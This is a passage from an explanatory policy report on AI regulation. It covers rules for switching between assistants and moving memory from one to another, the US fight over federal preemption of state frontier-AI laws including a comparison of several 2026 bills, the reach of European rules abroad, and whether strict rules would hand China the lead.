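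A 30% limit on news use would not affect any assistant today, since only 1% of people rely mainly on AI for news. It would also be hard to apply to a company that grew because people liked its product, as no regulator can sensibly order 100 million users to leave. It would make more sense to impose extra duties once an assistant supplies 30% of a country's news. The company could have to accept frequent independent tests and let users choose which news organisations the assistant draws on.

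Limits on owning several kinds of media may matter sooner. Musk controls both Grok and the social network X, where Grok answers questions about other people's posts. Google has the leading search engine and one of the largest assistants. Regulators should count search, social media and assistants together when they measure a company's influence on news. They should publish the figures before anyone sets a limit, because AI's share is still small and may not grow as fast as people expect.

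### Making it easy to change assistants

The owner of an AI system has less power to steer users who can easily switch to another one. The assistant built into a phone has a large advantage over its rivals because it can respond to a spoken command, read what is on the screen and act in other apps. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted binding measures requiring Google to give rivals equal access to such features on Android. The measures cover 11 features (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 2026), and Google must make most of the changes by August 1, 2027, according to BTW Media.

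A second set of measures requires Google to share anonymised search data, but not its algorithms, with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web. The data should help rivals find their own sources instead of repeating Google's.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, calls the draft Android measures well targeted, but the final version is weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) says that five features are now available only through a certification scheme that Google runs, which gives Google back some discretion over its competitors. Some checking is reasonable, because a malicious assistant that could read a phone's screen could steal passwords, but an independent body should do it.

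Britain is considering rules to help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. The Competition and Markets Authority published responses to its proposals on October 26 (*Google's general search services*, 2026).

Users also need to be able to take their history with them when they switch assistants. After a year, an assistant may know someone's job, family and preferences, and a new one would have to learn them again. To avoid this, Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their assistant write a handoff document for the new one. Britain now legally requires Google to offer its existing tool for moving search data, according to the Competition and Markets Authority. European privacy law lets people transfer data they have provided to a company, but generally not what the company has inferred from it, which may be the most useful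 part of an assistant's memory. The right to transfer data should cover these inferences, and users should be able to read and delete them before a new assistant gets a copy.

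## Should states, national governments or international bodies set the rules?

Britain and the European Union can make Google, an American company, treat rival assistants more fairly because Google wants to sell to people there. American states have similar power over AI developers, and Congress has argued since 2025 about whether to take that power away by passing a federal law that overrides, or "preempts", state law.

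### Ceilings and floors

A federal ceiling overrides stricter state rules, while a federal floor leaves them standing. Suppose Alder, the largest of the three invented companies, already obeys California's SB 53, and Congress then passes a weaker law on some points and a stronger one on others:

| Duty | California | Invented federal law | Alder's duty under a ceiling | Alder's duty under a floor |
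|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report most incidents | 15 days | 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Anonymous channel for employees | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the federal law were stricter than California's on every point, Alder would at first have the same duties whether that law set a floor or a ceiling. But a ceiling would stop California from adding stricter rules later in response to a new danger.

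### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Bullock says it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the plan depended on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. The plan had stalled in the courts by the following summer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

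On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal disclosure and audits in return for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those on civil rights.

Sources disagree about which state AI laws the draft federal bill would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's SB 315 would survive. But *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 315 and the California and New York frontier laws among those the draft would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA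 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the override could reach all three laws, so the Examiner was probably wrong about SB 315.

Bullock expects courts would read the ban even more broadly. He points to *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". Courts might likewise strike down a state rule about what chatbots may say to children if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains the model.

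The override drew opposition from the left and the right. Two union presidents gave the bill a "hard no", and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the override to state laws closely related to its own requirements. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan reported that the draft under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws. Under that draft, the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)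 and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies promptly wrote to Senate leaders, asking instead for minimum national standards that states could exceed.

After the November elections, the main new proposals were all for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. On November 19, the day Trahan summarised her revised FRONTIER Act, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The three released a draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. That week Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

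Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three and note that none overrides stronger state laws:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Every covered model needs approval | Commerce secretary can block dangerous models |
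| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Conditions for approval | Binding |
| Sponsors so far | Democratic | Democratic | Bipartisan |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. But most of its duties would begin 18 months after it became law, which would be December 2028 if the president signed it in June 2027. Until then, state laws would be almost the only binding disclosure rules in the country, which is a good reason not to override them early.

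### What the next Congress could pass

As of early December 2026, none of these bills is close to becoming law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The new Congress will therefore probably have to take them up.

A federal floor may be hard to enact. WilmerHale's count, which omits a few races, gives the Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills through the House, but they would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill because it left state laws standing, they would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override him.

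Democrats have several other plans. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the House, Beyer is starting an AI safety caucus with Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Public opinion should help them, since 91% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted safety guardrails. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican, doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", because AI companies fund so many politicians.

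Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If Congress does nothing, the practical alternative to state law may be more executive branch decisions like this one.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in an op-ed that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines" (DLA Piper, *US Federal*, 2026). A stolen model is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, and no state can run classified weapons tests or negotiate with China.

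Expertise is another strong argument for federal rules. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run its audit programme well, whereas the Commerce Department has written complicated technical rules for decades. He also warns that a New York financial regulator may face constitutional limits in supervising software companies in California. But Trahan's office put CAISI's budget at $15 million, so the federal government has yet to build much of its potential advantage in AI.

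The cost argument is weaker for the largest developers. Suppose 20 states pass different frontier laws, and each costs a company $400,000 a year in legal work. The total is $8 million a year, which Alder earns in about seven hours. That expense could bankrupt a startup, but the main duties in the frontier laws apply only to large developers. California's AB 2013 is a better example of a law that could burden startups, because it requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Congress could exempt small firms from that kind of rule without affecting SB 53.

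Different state rules don't necessarily conflict. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company can satisfy both by reporting to each within 72 hours. The case for a federal override is much stronger if one state requires a company to publish a test that another requires it to keep secret.

### The case for letting states act

States have been much faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress enacted none. Federal drafters also learned from the state laws, and Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions copied California's SB 53 almost word for word.

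States can also correct their mistakes. Colorado has replaced its controversial law on algorithmic bias with lighter requirements, which is some evidence that early rules need not last forever. But states learn little from one another if they all pass the same law. The three frontier laws are nearly identical on disclosure, so the most useful experiment is Illinois's audit requirement. It begins in 2028, and a three-year override passed in 2026 would have blocked it before the first audit.

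Bullock worries most about laws that don't exist yet. If models become more dangerous, states may be ready to pass rules in 2027, 2028 or 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. An override would block those rules even if Congress had stopped paying attention. The June draft's override would have expired after three years, but Roll Call reports that CAISI's authority would have expired then too. Congress could have been left without a federal regulator or three years of state experience to learn from.

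State enforcement is also a check on a federal government that is too friendly to a company. Trahan's office said the draft let state attorneys general enforce it so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But the Examiner reports that federal officials could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing their own. An administration could then settle with a company it favors for very little.

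The best objection to state AI rules is that they let one state govern the rest. Texans use models built under California's rules but can't vote in California. How serious this is depends on the rule. Requiring companies to publish their safety plans barely affects Texans, but a California ban on a useful model would affect them a great deal.

### Bullock's one-to-one preemption

Bullock would accept an override that removed a state rule only when a federal rule did the same job. He calls this one-to-one preemption and thinks most safety groups would support it or at least stop opposing the bill. It would have left many more laws standing than the June draft as he reads it:

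| State law | Federal replacement in the June draft | June draft | One-to-one preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Disclosure, incident reports and audits | Overridden | Overridden |
| California's training data summaries | None for smaller developers | Overridden | Probably stays |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to make child abuse images | None | Overridden | Stays |
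| Idaho's child safety rules for chatbots | None | Unclear | Stays |

Trahan's office said the draft would preserve general laws against child abuse images. But the Texas rule is aimed specifically at AI developers, so Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override it.

One-to-one preemption is a sensible compromise, but someone has to decide when two rules do the same job. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as New York allows. It would also have replaced part of California's watermarking law with voluntary standards, which companies could ignore. Congress should name the state provisions it is overriding, make each federal replacement at least as strict, and leave the state rule in force until the federal one applies. Otherwise a hostile or slow agency could create a gap by failing to write its regulations.

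### How one government's rules reach other countries

Companies often apply European rules worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." They do this when it is cheaper than making a separate product or leaving the market. Suppose an AI company called Alder makes $2 billion a year in profit in Europe. If obeying a European safety rule everywhere costs $50 million and training a separate European model costs $200 million, Alder will obey everywhere. If the rule also made the model less useful, and so cost Alder $500 million in other countries, Alder would train the separate model.

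Rules about training and security have more effect abroad than rules about features, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world but can easily change a menu in one country. Published documents cross borders most easily, since an Australian official can read a framework that California required a company to publish. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. Companies sometimes keep products out of a market instead of adapting them to its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its open-weight models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

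No international body can currently order a frontier developer to do anything. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it relies on national laws and leaves out national security. Treaties to limit development would need far more trust between governments than exists today. A more achievable approach is the one used in aviation, where an international organisation sets common standards and national regulators enforce them. For AI, governments could start with a shared form for incident reports and a duty to warn any country whose systems a model has entered, which would have helped Australia in June 2026. Under the June draft, federal agencies would have to form coalitions with allies on research and technical standards, a modest step in this direction.

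### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would make the United States less competitive against China, Newsweek reports. People often make the same argument against regulation in general, but China regulates AI too, and its chatbot rules are closer to licensing than any American statute. Since 2023, developers there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should try at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.

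But these checks mostly concern political content and don't cover models that a company uses only for research, so they probably do little to slow work at the frontier. Stricter rules may be coming. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Neither the plan nor the essay is binding, but they make it harder to assume that China will race whatever the danger.

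China also has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A training run that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at the Chinese site, if both used their chips equally well. The estimate compares single sites rather than countries, and a Chinese company could divide the work among several sites.

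Chinese models are only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese developers can learn from the American models' outputs. With so short a lead, the risk of losing it is a good reason to oppose long approval delays or a pause that binds only American companies. It is a very weak reason to oppose disclosure or audits, which take staff time but don't stop a company from training its next model.

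Amodei would accept a verifiable pause if it included China, but thinks that is unlikely. Newsweek reports that he would instead combine strong regulation in democracies with tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. If large numbers of chips do reach China that way, stopping them could protect more of the American lead than dropping a 30-day safety review.
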